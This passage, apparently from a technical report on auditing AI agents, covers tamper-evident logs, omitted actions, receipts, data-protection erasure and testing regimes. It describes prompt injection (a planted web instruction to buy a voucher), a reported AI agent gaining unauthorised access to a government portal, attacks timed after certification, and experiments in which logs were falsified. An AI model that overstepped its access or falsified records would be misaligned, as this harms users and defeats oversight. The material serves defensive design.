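They would find out by comparing heads. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots can't both be correct, and the operator's signatures prove that it issued both. Crosby and Wallach suggest that anyone who receives a head should immediately pass it on to auditors, who compare the heads they receive. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and someone checks every head.

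*Witnesses* make this comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last head it signed for a log. It asks for a consistency proof before signing the next one, so an honest witness never signs both versions. Suppose there are five witnesses and the user's app accepts only heads signed by at least four of them. Two conflicting heads would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. But the app can't accept new heads when two witnesses are offline. Witnesses see hashes and the size of the log but don't need to see the entries.

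The operator can also *anchor* the log by regularly depositing its root somewhere the operator can't later change it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that has an outside authority timestamp its roots. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a legal presumption of integrity, which could help a user in court. But a timestamp shows only that a root existed at a certain time, so an operator with two versions of the log could have both timestamped.

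*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that links each agent action to the previous one in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 actions. The recorder combines each tree's root with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. It then writes the new 32-byte result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Anyone can read the result there, but the blockchain contains none of the log's text.

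On test data, recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The delay is negligible next to a call to a railway's website. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but the recorder could do that in the background.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone revealed every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last entry, which has no successor, and it never revealed a second version of the log. With anchoring, the recorder detected every case. These results largely follow from the design. The nine detections also assume that the attacker didn't recalculate the later hashes. A dishonest operator would recalculate them, so the protection against one comes from the anchored roots.

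The cost of anchoring depends on the network and the batch size. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network and estimated that anchoring 100,000 actions in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten would raise the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95, but at one action a second, they would leave at most about 10 seconds of the log unanchored instead of 100.

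| Protection | Cost | Whom or what the user must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | Little computation, but outside organisations have to run them | Enough witnesses not to collude with the operator |
| Public blockchain | From a few dollars to thousands per 100,000 actions | The network to stay available and keep its history |
| Write-once storage | A special device or storage service, and someone to manage it | Whoever makes and manages the storage |
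| Trusted hardware | Suitable chips, and software adapted to them | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to attack |

Unlike the others, write-once storage can protect the entries themselves from deletion. But many products enforce the rule in software, so an insider with full access to the disks may be able to get around it. Trusted hardware can hold the latest root in a chip that the operator's ordinary software can't alter.

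According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and a blockchain becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party. A charter can establish that agreement in advance by naming acceptable witnesses, such as consumer organisations or regulators, so witnesses seem a better choice than a blockchain for most users. Someone also has to notice when new heads stop arriving, because an operator can rewrite any entries made since the last head it submitted.

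### Actions that never reach the log

None of these methods reveals an action that the operator or its software never logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails that the user permitted. In the second, it also sends a third email without permission and leaves it out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, hashes, signatures and anchored roots. No check that reads only these records can tell the histories apart, so an honest auditor has to answer "undecidable". *Mandato* therefore claims too much in stating that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify completeness without trusting the operator.

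Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran several coding agents while keeping a separate ledger of the messages between each agent's framework and its model. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither it nor the refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records left out replies it had refused for this or one other reason. Those records contained no false statements and no sign that anything was missing.

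Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to another coding agent, aider, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it didn't reveal the tampering. Zhao reports that the separate ledger exposed the false records in all 28.

Checking a log against a second record reveals tampering more reliably than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a panel of people identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Of the three AI models tested, the one that flagged the most records caught 85% of the altered copies but also flagged 42% of the originals. On a separate set of runs, comparing each record with a ledger kept by the researchers revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised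 no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. However, an operator that kept both the record and the ledger could leave the same action out of each.

PunkGo's guarantee of completeness has the same limit. It covers actions that agents submit, but an agent runs a command itself and then reports the result, which PunkGo doesn't verify. PunkGo also keeps no record of actions it refuses, so a user wouldn't learn that the assistant had tried to open the mailbox ten times. Zhang argues that every attempt uses up some of the agent's resource budget, which discourages probing. But the published procedure checks permission before deducting anything from the budget, so a refused attempt seems to use none of it. A charter should require the log to include refused attempts, since they are often the first sign that something is wrong.

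### Making omissions visible

One remedy is to log an action before allowing it. Zhou's CATP connects to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, through a hook that runs before each tool call. CATP checks the call against the user's rules, writes the decision to disk and only then returns permission. If the write fails, the call doesn't go ahead. In eight tests with the real programs, the agents followed every decision, and when 20 calls arrived at once, the log contained all 20. Checking the rules and forcing the write to disk added a median of about 85 milliseconds to each call.

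This prevents a crash or a full disk from causing an unrecorded action. It works only for actions that pass through the hook, so it depends on complete mediation. The entry also shows only that the agent had permission to act, so the system should add a second entry with the result. If a €75 ticket purchase had no result entry, the user would know to check with the railway. Recording results can also fail, as in one test where Codex edited a file but never sent the signal that should have followed.

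Zhou also found two ways in which a correctly signed record can mislead. CATP issues signed receipts that refer to log entries. Its first checker verified the signatures but didn't compare the contents, so it accepted five receipts that contradicted the entries they cited, for example by giving a different decision. Zhou fixed this, but the second problem remains. CATP translates each call into a common format before hashing it, and in one constructed test, two commands with different effects became identical, so no later check could recover which one the agent had requested.

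Sequence numbers can reveal missing log entries. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. Each recorder numbers what passes through it, so a log that runs 1, 2, 4 is missing entry 3.

The operator must not assign the numbers, because it could leave out the third action and number the fourth one 3. The railway could instead number all orders under "grant-58" and include the number in each confirmation. The user would also have to ask the railway for the latest number, since leaving out the last order creates no gap in the numbering. As *HANSARD* acknowledges, numbering doesn't help with actions taken through a route nobody monitors.

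A stronger remedy is for the service to keep the second record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which every service signs a receipt for what an agent asked it to do. For the train ticket, it would work like this:

1. The assistant's permission token contains the user's public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature protects it from being swapped.
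2. After handling the order, the railway writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The railway encrypts the receipt so that only the user can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log with witnesses.
4. The user later searches the log for receipts belonging to that token, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the receipts.

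The assistant and its operator can't forge a receipt because they don't have the railway's signing key, and they can't remove one from the public log unnoticed. If the €210 payment is missing from the operator's own log, the receipt shows the omission.

Sello needs little computing time or storage. On a laptop, the service created a receipt in about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a public log, and each receipt took up 467 bytes. A user's computer could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

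Receipts still leave gaps. An agent that deletes files on its own machine calls no outside service, so nobody issues a receipt. A service can collude with the operator. The public log can also return ten valid receipts when there are twenty, because an inclusion proof shows only that a receipt is in the log, not that the search found every matching receipt. Figuera suggests submitting receipts to several logs, or downloading a whole log and searching it locally.

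The search also works only if the user knows about every token. If an operator secretly obtained a second one, the user wouldn't look for its receipts. And if the operator issues the tokens, it can put its own encryption key in them, so that the user can't read the receipts. As with spending limits, the user is better protected when the railway or the user's own device issues the token.

The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A charter could change this by requiring receipts for payments, but it would have to bind the railways and shops as well as the agents' operators.

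Users already have some other records to check the agent's log against. A bank statement lists payments whether or not the agent logged them, and a mail provider's sent folder does the same for messages. Zhao recommends comparing such records with the log in both directions. A payment that appears only on the statement suggests an omission, and one that appears only in the log may be invented or still pending.

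A mismatch doesn't always show who caused it. In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account or credential would settle whether a person sent it.

Comparing records works best for payments and messages, which other companies also record. It is harder to check what the assistant has read. The assistant could open the calendar without logging it, and the user could find out only if the calendar company records each access and lets the user see that record.

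## Deciding what the log records and who may read it

The log entry "payment-helper paid 210 euros for train ticket" can pass every integrity check without showing who gave the helper the job, which limit the gateway applied, or whether the railway issued a ticket. The software has to record those facts at the time, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them months later.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight kinds of information about each action. The table arranges them by the question they answer and adds two more that a charter needs, the grant and the facts behind the decision.

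| Question | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Who authorised this? | The grant, a hash of the user's signed receipt, every agent that the authority passed through, and any later approval with the text on the user's screen |
| Under which rule? | The version of the rules, the facts that the decision component received, and its answer |
| What prompted it? | Hashes of the documents and tool outputs that the agent had read |
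| What happened? | The call that the agent proposed, the call that the gateway sent, and the service's response |
| Which software was running? | Versions of the agent, its tools and the gateway |

The log needs separate fields for the chain of authority and the sources of information. Surapani and colleagues treat these as two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and one for where content came from. In the invoice attack, the first graph would show an ordinary handover from the agent to the finance sub-agent. An investigator would need the second to learn that the payment instruction came from an email.

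Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests on invented incidents, every result was relevant when they searched the fields for policy decisions or delegations. With a plain text search, only 1.3% of the results for policy decisions and 7.7% of those for delegations were relevant. Fields designed for these searches were certain to give better results, but the size of the difference matters to a user with thousands of entries.

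Their recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some model providers forbid customers to log it. This leaves less evidence for a user who suspects that the assistant favoured a partner's train. The log could instead include the list of offers the assistant received. The user would then see that the assistant had passed over a €62 ticket for one at €79, but not why.

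### An entry for a refused purchase

On Tuesday the gateway refused the €50 gift voucher that a web page had told the assistant to buy. A complete entry could look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
{
  "entry": 212,
  "time": "2026-12-08T10:12:09Z",
  "grant": { "id": "grant-58", "receipt": "sha256:5b0e..." },
  "delegation": ["user-7f3e", "travel-assistant"],
  "approval": null,
  "proposed": { "action": "payForTicket", "offer": "9020",
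                "description": "train ticket to Lyon" },
  "readBefore": [
    { "kind": "calendar", "hash": "sha256:a3f7..." },
    { "kind": "web page", "hash": "sha256:e81d..." } ],
  "facts": { "itemType": "GiftVoucher", "priceCents": 5000,
             "currency": "EUR", "committedCents": 7500,
             "source": "railway offer lookup" },
  "rules": "sha256:20c4...",
  "decision": { "answer": "deny", "matchingRules": [],
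                "reason": "no rule permits buying a GiftVoucher" },
  "sent": null,
  "serviceResponse": null,
  "software": { "agent": "sha256:77b2...", "tools": "sha256:0d5c...",
                "gateway": "sha256:91fa..." },
  "previous": "sha256:c6d8..."
}
```

The list of matching rules is empty because no rule permits buying a voucher, so the user needs the exact version of the rules to repeat the decision.

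The entry contains both the assistant's description of the item and the railway's own data. If it contained only the description, the gateway would seem to have refused a legitimate purchase for no reason. The mismatch between the two gives an investigator a reason to look at the web page. But the page may have changed since Tuesday, so its hash helps only if someone kept a copy.

The user can also check the entry against the railway's records, which should show a lookup for offer 9020 and no order. If the payment helper had proposed the purchase, its entry should also include the hash of the entry in which the assistant handed over the job. When a purchase goes through, the result entry should include the railway's order number.

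Every program has to format an entry the same way before hashing it. One program might write a price as 5000 and another as 5000.0, which gives two hashes for the same fact. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a strict form of the binary data format CBOR, which fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers.

### A permanent record and the right to erasure

A log like this soon contains a lot of personal data about the user and about people who never agreed to be recorded. When the assistant moves a client's meeting, for example, the entry may include the client's name and email address. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The exceptions include a legal duty to keep the data and the need to pursue or defend a legal claim.

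An operator can erase an entry's text without breaking a Merkle tree, because the proofs for other entries need only its hash, but the remaining hash still poses a problem.

The simplest design keeps the text in an ordinary database and puts only its hash and a few details, such as the time and the tool's name, in the log. To erase an entry, the operator deletes the database record. But the hash stays in the log, so someone can guess the deleted text and check each guess against it. If the only unknowns are which of 100 railways was used and a price of up to €200, to the cent, there are 2 million combinations, and a laptop can try them all in seconds.

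The software can prevent this with a *salt*, a random string like the ones in AP2's mandates, stored with the text. Once the operator has deleted both, nobody can test a guess. Anyone who kept a copy of both can still prove what the entry contained, which is useful if that person is the user.

In the last design, the log itself holds the encrypted text, and the operator destroys the key when someone asks for erasure. This suits logs with many copies, since nobody has to find and delete each one. But the user can't verify that the operator destroyed every copy of the key, and future advances may break the encryption.

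Destroying an entry's key would not erase the entry in Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, because the operator could calculate the key again. The recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each entry from the batch key. It stores the encrypted text outside the log, so the operator can delete that text instead. A system that relies on destroying keys needs an independent random key for each entry. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 keys fill only 3.2 megabytes.

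European guidance is sceptical that hashing or encrypting personal data protects it sufficiently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, salted hashes remain personal data and destroying a key protects people only until someone breaks the encryption. EFDPO's *EDPB adopts guidelines on processing personal data through blockchains* (2025) summarised the 2025 draft's general rule as keeping personal data off a blockchain if storing it there conflicts with data-protection principles. The same concern applies to Figuera's Sello, which puts encrypted receipts in a public log.

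Whether a remnant is anonymous can also depend on who has it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, explain that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic means of identifying the person. The draft treats data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about that person. A witness that receives only the root of a large tree would probably hold anonymous data. A hosting company that stores the log for the operator would not, because the draft judges the company's position from the operator's perspective.

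It seems risky for an operator to rely on the argument that a salted hash becomes anonymous once the text and the salt are gone, since a backup may still contain both, and the time and the tool's name often remain beside the hash. Anchoring can also reveal information. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the sender's identity and the time of each batch are public on the blockchain. If every user had a separate series of batches, outsiders could see when a particular user's agent was active. An operator can avoid this by putting many users' entries in one tree.

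Keeping salted hashes in the log and the text outside it, with a time limit on both, seems safest. The operator can start a new log each month and delete an old one entirely when its retention period ends. Any earlier erasure should leave a signed entry with the date and the reason. Otherwise an operator could delete an embarrassing record and falsely claim that someone had requested it.

### How long to keep it

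Once Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act apply, providers and professional users of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, requires something different. The GDPR sets no fixed maximum, but it forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. An operator can often satisfy both laws by keeping the events that the AI Act requires and erasing the text of emails much sooner.

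The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs probably wouldn't apply to a travel assistant, so its operator needs another reason to keep records, such as possible disputes. Six months may be too short for disputes about payments. The EU's second Payment Services Directive gives customers up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and a charter could set the same period for keeping entries about spending. Before erasing anything at the user's request, the app should offer the user a copy.

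### Who may read the log

| Reader | What they need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Every entry under their grants, including refusals, soon after the event | The entries contain other people's data |
| The operator | Enough to repair faults and investigate attacks | It learns far more about the user than the service requires |
| An affected third party | Entries about actions that affected them | They don't know that the agent acted |
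| An auditor | A sample that the auditor chooses | The operator supplies only harmless entries |
| A regulator | The full record of a suspected breach | One demand opens other people's entries |

A log that only the operator can read is of little use to the user, however good its proofs are. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, but a company normally has a month to reply and may withhold parts whose disclosure would harm others. A month is too long for someone who wants to stop an agent today. The user's app should show new entries as they arrive, and the operator's staff should have to record a reason before opening the text of an entry.

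Auditors rarely need the whole log. With Bindschaedler and colleagues' keys, an operator can open three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. The auditor should pick the three after the operator publishes the root, so the operator can't prepare a clean sample. A regulator that obtains a batch key can open every entry in that batch, including unrelated users' entries. Independent keys would also prevent this.

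None of these keys helps if the operator refuses to hand over the text. An anchored root proves that a record existed, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the parties need a separate way to obtain its contents. For a charter, the user's own copy could provide them.

Affected third parties have the weakest position, as an incident in Australia showed. On 18 June 2026 (UTC), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

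Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after documenting the incident. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon.

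The agency itself had not detected the access. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the authorities were investigating why. OpenAI had enough information to discover what had happened, but the agency couldn't search OpenAI's records and had no reason to ask. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had mishandled its response.

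A charter therefore needs a duty to notify the people and organisations an agent has harmed, with a deadline and an agreed contact. If the deadline starts only when the operator discovers the harm, an operator that never reviews its logs never has to notify anyone, so the charter should also require regular reviews. Operators also have to keep their records long enough to review them. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, a review in August might have found nothing. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but this is not yet law.

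### Joining records across organisations

To reconstruct one train purchase, an investigator may need records from the operator, the railway and the bank. The operator files the purchase under "grant-58", the railway under an order number and the bank under a card transaction. Price and time may be enough to match the three records, unless the user bought two €60 tickets that morning.

A shared reference number would solve this but would also let the companies combine what they know about the user. It is better to give each company a different random number and keep the list that connects the numbers on the user's device.

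Accurate timestamps can still cause errors when records use different time zones. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) dates the Australian incident to 18 June, while the later timeline gives 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June. Both are correct because the timeline uses Australian Eastern Standard Time, which is ten hours ahead of UTC. Similarly, OpenAI's email of 10 September was sent on 9 September in UTC. Someone who combines the UTC date of the incident with the Australian date of the email will count 84 days between them instead of 83.

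Records should use UTC, but a clock can still be wrong. Suppose the gateway approves a ticket at 16:59:50 on Friday, ten seconds before the grant expires, and the railway's clock is a minute slow. The railway's record will show the order arriving before the gateway approved it. If the order includes the hash of the gateway's approval, an investigator can tell that the approval came first, whatever the clocks showed. The hash doesn't prove that the order arrived before the deadline, so the charter also has to specify which clock determines that.

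Secrecy is harder to deal with. The bank can't show the railway its customer's account, the railway can't open its passenger records to the operator, and the operator may treat its instructions to the agent as a trade secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that each handover include a signed token stating its scope. If agents from two companies then disagree about whether one authorised the other, an outsider could check that point without reading either company's full log.

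For ordinary purchases, the user is often the only person entitled to ask all three companies for their records, so it makes sense to join the records on the user's device. The companies would have to supply these records in a machine-readable format, since few people will match order numbers by hand.

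## Testing whether the system keeps its promises

An auditor or a buyer can test most of these mechanisms before anyone trusts them with money, but only if the promise is specific enough. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our assistant respects your limits" specifies none of these. A testable version would be "every purchase the assistant made from 7 to 11 December 2026 was within version 1 of the grant, according to the railway's orders and the bank's charges", with the rule that a single purchase outside the grant refutes it. The tester and the operator should agree on all this before anyone opens the records, so that the operator can't pick whichever records look best.

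### An acceptance test for the train journey

| Promise | Must succeed | Must fail | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reading the personal calendar; buying a €75 train ticket | Reading the work calendar; buying a €50 gift voucher described as a train ticket; sending an email | The calendar company's access record, the railway's orders, the mail provider's sent folder |
| Running total | A €120 ticket, then one for €80 | A €90 ticket after the €120 one; the second of two €150 tickets requested at the same moment | Orders and bank charges under the grant, which must not exceed €200 |
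| Sub-agent | The payment helper, limited to €80, buys a €75 ticket | The helper buys a €90 ticket, reads the calendar, or removes the €80 limit from its token | Refusals recorded by the railway and the calendar company |
| Withdrawal | The expense assistant still reads receipts; the user can still cancel a ticket | New purchases; the waiting order to buy below €60; purchases by a restored copy of the assistant | The time of the last order and charge, compared with the time of the withdrawal |
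| Log | The user reads every entry, including refusals, and checks it against a saved log head | Altering, deleting or leaving out an entry without anyone being able to tell | Log heads held outside the operator; the railway's and the bank's records |

Each test needs a fresh copy of the grant and test accounts at the services, so that earlier purchases don't use up the budget.

A gateway that refuses every request would pass the first three rows of the "must fail" column but would be useless. Surapani and colleagues point out that studies almost always omit the false denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses.

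A refusal also has to happen for the right reason. If the €90 order fails because the railway's test server is down, the tester hasn't learned whether the budget is enforced. The tester can rule this out by checking that a permitted purchase succeeds just before and just after the forbidden one. The tester should also send the forbidden request straight to the gateway, because if they ask the assistant for a voucher instead, the model may decline without sending the gateway a request.

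Zhao allows three verdicts. One verified purchase outside the grant contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the records must show that they cover every purchase and that each one complied. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent emails a document after the user confirms it in a chat window. The firm's policy requires a grant from its authorization server. The server's log is complete and contains no grant for that email, so the claim is contradicted. In another case, the server has lost its log for the hour when the email was sent. Nobody can tell whether a grant existed, so the auditor reports the email as undecidable and the lost log as a separate failing.

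### What the agent could still have done

An assistant might complete 300 errands without opening the user's mailbox, even if its credential allows that access. One planted instruction on the 301st errand could then be enough to make it open the mailbox. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to examine both what an agent did and which unauthorized effects remained possible. Normal runs can leave excess access unused, and they rarely include the timeouts and simultaneous requests that expose coordination failures.

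The tester has to examine the running system to find the remaining authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing one deployed agent and listing every destructive action it can take without a new human decision. The list should include actions through other services, ways to create new credentials, and controls that change the policy. For each action, the tester records which identity enforces the limit, what the action could affect, and the observed evidence of whether the system allows it.

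For the travel assistant, the tester would take the credentials held by the assistant's process and try to use them without the assistant. They would send an order directly to the railway, try the mail service, request a wider token, and try to change the €200 in Rule 3. They should also check whether the same credentials can delete both the log and its backups. The tester should do all this in a test account, since some of the attempts may work.

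This method finds only the routes the tester thinks of. An outside service may also pass data on in ways its interface doesn't reveal, and can start doing so without changing the interface. Zhou and Zhang suggest trying a tool in an isolated environment, recording the data it sends out, and comparing different versions of it. The tester should therefore repeat the test after every significant update.

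### What 300 clean runs prove

If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails in 1% of runs has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. A tester who sees 300 clean runs can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the exact minimum for this claim at 299 runs.

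If none of n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, uses this approximation to plan a few hundred runs for each condition where the aim is to show a damage rate below 1%. A limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean runs. If one of 300 runs fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the tester can't lower it again by fixing the fault and repeating only that run.

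Even 1% is a lot for payments. If an operator's assistants make 100,000 purchases a day, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 1,000 bad ones.

The calculation also requires independent runs, and repeating a test doesn't always produce them. Buying the same €75 ticket 300 times through a gateway with fixed rules is close to running one test, because the gateway does the same thing each time. Testers learn more about such software by testing at the boundaries, for example with totals of €200.00 and €200.01, or with purchases one second before and one second after the deadline. Repeated runs are more useful for testing the model, whose behaviour varies, and for finding faults that depend on timing.

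The limit applies only to cases like those tested, so 300 bookings with one railway are weak evidence about refunds with another. Kaur lists having representative inputs and having enough of them as separate conditions. The measured failure rate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Counting only completed payments gives a lower rate than counting every attempt that reached the payment service. For tasks with many steps, *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test.

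Tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the system overspends only when a payment times out just as the user withdraws permission, which happens once in 100,000 errands. A test with 300 errands has a 0.3% chance of including this case, so the tester has to cause the timeout deliberately. *ANI-Gamut* replays the same faults against different designs, so that differences in damage aren't simply due to luck.

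An attacker isn't limited to typical cases. A sentence that fools the assistant every time may be absent from all 300 runs, and once the attacker finds it, the average failure rate no longer matters. Tests by skilled attackers help if their methods succeed much more often against a weak system than against a strong one. In Kaur's example, a method breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed attack by this method is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean runs of an ordinary test meant to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But testers seldom know these success rates.

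No finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until the system is certified before acting, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Until the attack begins, the tester sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so a stricter statistical test doesn't help. In randomized trials on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks that started after certification caused an estimated 1.98 additional security violations per four tasks.

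Singh proposes to keep monitoring and to revoke the certificate permanently if violations accumulate. Against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and its current reading, this reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks. Revocation also stopped legitimate tasks, so some of that reduction may come from work that never ran. A charter should still let auditors withdraw certificates, because a one-off test stops protecting users once an attacker knows it has finished.

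### What a proof adds

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system satisfies a property in every case its model covers, including cases nobody tested. For example, it could show that the gateway's total never exceeds €200, regardless of the order in which the gateway processes simultaneous purchases.

Ibrahim and Li prove something similar about their delegation graph. Whenever the system authorizes an agent, there must be a person who had the permission, a valid chain of delegation from that person, and a valid scope and session. So if a withdrawal leaves no person for whom all three hold, the system refuses the agent. The proof covers every possible graph, which three hundred test runs could not do.

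The proof applies only to permission schemes that are well formed and meet the conditions Ibrahim and Li set out. Because it concerns the design, it doesn't cover a server with a programming error, a gateway that never received the withdrawal, or a route that bypasses the check. It also can't show that the rules express what the user wanted. A verified gateway will enforce a grant of €2,000 even if that amount was a mistake.

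In practice, formal proofs usually don't cover the software that blocks forbidden actions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users set permissions for agents. Eleven had some formal basis for their policies, but none had verified enforcement. Michael and Roesner think verifying enforcement would be worth the effort, because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent and everything else can remain untrusted. A buyer who hears that a product is "formally verified" should ask which component the proof covers and what it assumes about the rest.

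### A withdrawal drill

Surapani and colleagues sketch a test in which a user gives an agent permission to query a database for an hour, then withdraws it after 45 minutes. Queries made before then must work, and a query at minute 50 must fail. The tester must also check what happens to a query already in transit at minute 45, and whether the agent can reuse a stored credential.

For the train journey, a drill could go like this:

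1. The tester starts the assistant and the payment helper, leaves a "buy below €60" order waiting at the railway, and sends a purchase moments before the withdrawal.
2. They withdraw the grant in the app, as a user would, and note the time.
3. They try to buy a ticket through the assistant, through the helper, from every older session, from a restored backup, and directly with each stored token.
4. They drop the price below €60 in the railway's test system and see whether the waiting order goes through.
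5. They repeat the drill with one gateway disconnected and check that the app shows the withdrawal as incomplete.
6. They compare the app's report with the railway's orders and the bank's charges.

Tests of whether a permission has ended need to include older sessions. Michael and Roesner tried out Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in May and June 2026 and found no way in the app to revoke access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when they reopened it, so a tester who opened only a new session would have concluded that the permission was gone. As far as they could tell, the only ways to end that access permanently were to use the operating system's settings, where available, or to uninstall the app.

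### A log-gap test

The tester carries out a known set of actions, including some that the gateway should refuse, and then asks the operator for the log. The railway, the bank and the mail provider supply their own records separately. The tester compares these records with the log, looking for actions that appear in one but not the other. In a test copy of the system, the tester should also delete an entry, recompute the hashes, sign the shortened log, and check whether the user's app detects the deletion.

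Buyers will usually have to arrange the second record themselves. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The second record should be made as close as possible to where the action takes effect. In one experiment, software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so a separate ledger of messages to the model contained the same false result. A record of how the test program itself ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, if a faulty gateway reports a €90 ticket as costing €60 to both the assistant and the log, the conversation will look consistent, and only the railway or the bank can reveal the error.

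The matching rule must also catch false entries that copy genuine text. Dai and colleagues gave a model their rules and asked it to insert false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence succeeded, because the sentence only had to appear somewhere in the ledger. They then let each ledger entry match only one log entry, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed. However, the stricter rule raised false alarms on 2 of 21 genuine records from one framework. Under this rule, two logged €60 purchases for the train journey must match two different orders.

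### Seven requirements as a checklist

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements (R1 to R7) for authorizing agents. They rated how fully ten families of mechanisms, such as OAuth, capability tokens and sandboxes, cover each one. The table restates each requirement as a question for a buyer and gives the best rating any family received.

| Requirement | Question for the buyer | Best coverage | What remains open |
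|---|---|---|---|
| R1: attribution | Can the system trace each important action to a named person? | Substantial | Tracing across organisations |
| R2: explicit delegation | Can a reviewer read exactly what the payment helper may do? | Substantial | A shared way to express the task's purpose |
| R3: narrowing | Does each handover pass on no more authority than the sender has? | Complete, for capability systems | Proving this to a service that uses another format |
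| R4: limits on combination | Does anything limit what the agent can learn by combining permitted sources? | Partial | A limit on total information use that fits the task |
| R5: time limits and withdrawal | Does withdrawal also stop calls that are waiting or under way? | Substantial | Permissions that end with the task instead of at a set time |
| R6: enforcement at each call | Can a check outside the model refuse every call? | Complete, for sandboxes | Telling a permitted payment from a forbidden one |
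| R7: audit | Can the user contest a finished action with evidence from the log? | Substantial | Joining records from several organisations |

"Complete" refers only to the job a mechanism is designed to do, such as a sandbox's job of controlling which files and network addresses a program can reach.

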